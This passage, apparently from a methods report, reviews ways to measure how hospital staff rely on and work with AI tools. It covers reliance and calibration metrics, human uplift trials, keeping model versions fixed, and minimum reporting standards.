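Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, offers a set of measures that the hospital could calculate from logs of first answers, AI answers, final answers, correct answers and times. They cover the quality of decisions, reliance, harm and learning. For example, harm includes cases where someone abandons a correct answer after seeing the AI's. Two of the measures can mislead:

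- reliance slope = share of the AI's correct answers people end up with - share of its wrong answers they end up with
- calibration gap = average distance between confidence and correctness, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0

A person can have a positive reliance slope without being able to tell when the AI is right, which is what a high slope is supposed to show. In the earlier 1,000-case example, the person followed the AI in a random 40% of disagreements, so she could not tell when it was right. Her final answer still matched the AI's in 760 of the 850 cases where it was right (89%) and 90 of the 150 where it was wrong (60%), a slope of 29 percentage points. The slope is positive because she often reached the AI's correct answers on her own, and it is zero when calculated only from disagreements.

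The calibration gap can reward overconfidence. Someone who is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has a gap of 0.42. Someone equally accurate who always reports 100% confidence has a better score, 0.30. Squaring each distance before averaging corrects this, giving 0.21 for the first person and 0.30 for the second. Hullman's team recommends scoring rules of this kind, under which people score best by reporting their true beliefs.

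Human uplift studies measure how much AI improves people's performance compared with a control group. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. The median study had 110 participants. A two-by-two trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the interaction was at least 1.07 standard deviations, which is very large.

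The experts described problems that the hospital would also face. Participants usually know they are using AI, so their expectations can affect the results, and people in the control group may secretly use AI. Suggested remedies include lending participants restricted laptops and not penalizing those who admit to breaking the rules.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, want AI developers to test how well people work with their systems as well as how well the systems work alone. As a first step, they propose giving real software problems to a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working together live, and a person and an AI working at different times. Researchers would measure quality, time, whether people were right to accept the AI's suggestions, and unaided skill before and after. The paper's wider list of measures also includes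 people's sense of control. The proposed experiment is close to a joint study, but it does not vary the AI's reliability.

Hullman and colleagues ask whether participants had enough information to make a good decision. In a simplified version of their example, an AI predicts whether flights will be late, and it is right for 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 5% of all flights are late, only 17% of its warnings of a delay are correct, but if half are late, 80% are correct. A participant who does not know how common delays are cannot tell whether to follow a warning, so a researcher should not call the choice over-reliance or under-reliance. Of 39 studies that drew conclusions about flawed decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. The others can still show that AI changed accuracy, but not that people used it badly.

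| Proposal | What it measures | What it leaves out | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Decisions, reliance, harm and learning | Stated trust and total working time | Not as a whole; the paper calls for validation |
| Paskov and colleagues | The effect of access to AI on performance | Specific measures of trust and control | The advice draws on real trials, but the paper does not test the remedies |
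| Kulveit and colleagues | Results, time, reliance, learning and sense of control | Separate variation of AI reliability | The proposed benchmark has not been run |
| Hullman and colleagues | Whether an experiment can support claims about bad decisions | Checking time and control arrangements | They applied the standard to published studies, but methods for separating causes of error need more work |

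### When AI changes faster than trials

The AI used in a trial with thousands of participants may be out of date by the time the trial ends. One expert Paskov's team interviewed pointed out that researchers cannot simply rerun a human study with a new model, as they can with a benchmark. The objection holds for precise results, such as the number of seconds an AI saves per report.

Results about how people respond to errors may last longer, especially if the study includes an AI better than today's. The hospital could prepare drafts with error rates of 10%, 2% and 0.5%, then use the results from whichever rate is closest to a new model's. This assumes that people would respond similarly to the new model's drafts, which a smaller follow-up study could check. This method works less well for agents, because output prepared in advance cannot respond to what a person asks.

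Researchers also need to keep the AI version fixed during the trial. If the supplier updates it for everyone at once, comparisons between groups can still be fair, but the results apply to a changing system. If only some participants get the update, the comparison may no longer be valid. A hospital that introduces a tool in stages can randomize the order of departments and learn from the roll-out at little extra cost.

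Kulveit and colleagues suggest using simulated people for early tests and real participants for systems close to release. They acknowledge that simulations underrepresent fatigue and bias. Both can affect how well people check an AI's work, so simulated people are a poor substitute for real participants in the final test.

### When a narrow study is enough

The hospital does not need the full design if it has already chosen a control arrangement, will keep the same kind of staff and AI, and only wants to know whether the tool saves time without adding errors. A randomised comparison of work with and without the tool can show this, as long as it measures quality and counts the time spent checking the tool's output.

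A narrow study is also enough if no plausible interaction would change the decision. Suppose the tool saves 10 minutes per report, and even the least careful reviewers lose only 3 of those minutes to extra repairs. The hospital can then adopt the tool without first measuring trust. The hospital needs more evidence if it plans to remove a review step, give the tool to less experienced staff, or use it where rare mistakes could cause serious harm.

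Even a narrow study can report enough for others to judge where its results apply:

| What to report | Minimum detail |
|---|---|
| Control arrangement | Who sees the AI's output and when, what they may change, and who decides |
| AI | Version, error rate in the study, and what participants knew about it |
| Results | Scores for people alone, the AI alone and both together, split by whether the AI was right |
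| Time | Total time until the work is usable, including checking and repairs |
| Reliance | How often people followed the AI when they disagreed, and how researchers obtained their first answers |
| Trust | The exact question and when people answered it, or a statement that nobody asked |
| Interactions | Each estimate with its confidence interval, or a statement that the study did not test for any |
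| Change over time | Feedback given, length of use, and later results with and without AI |
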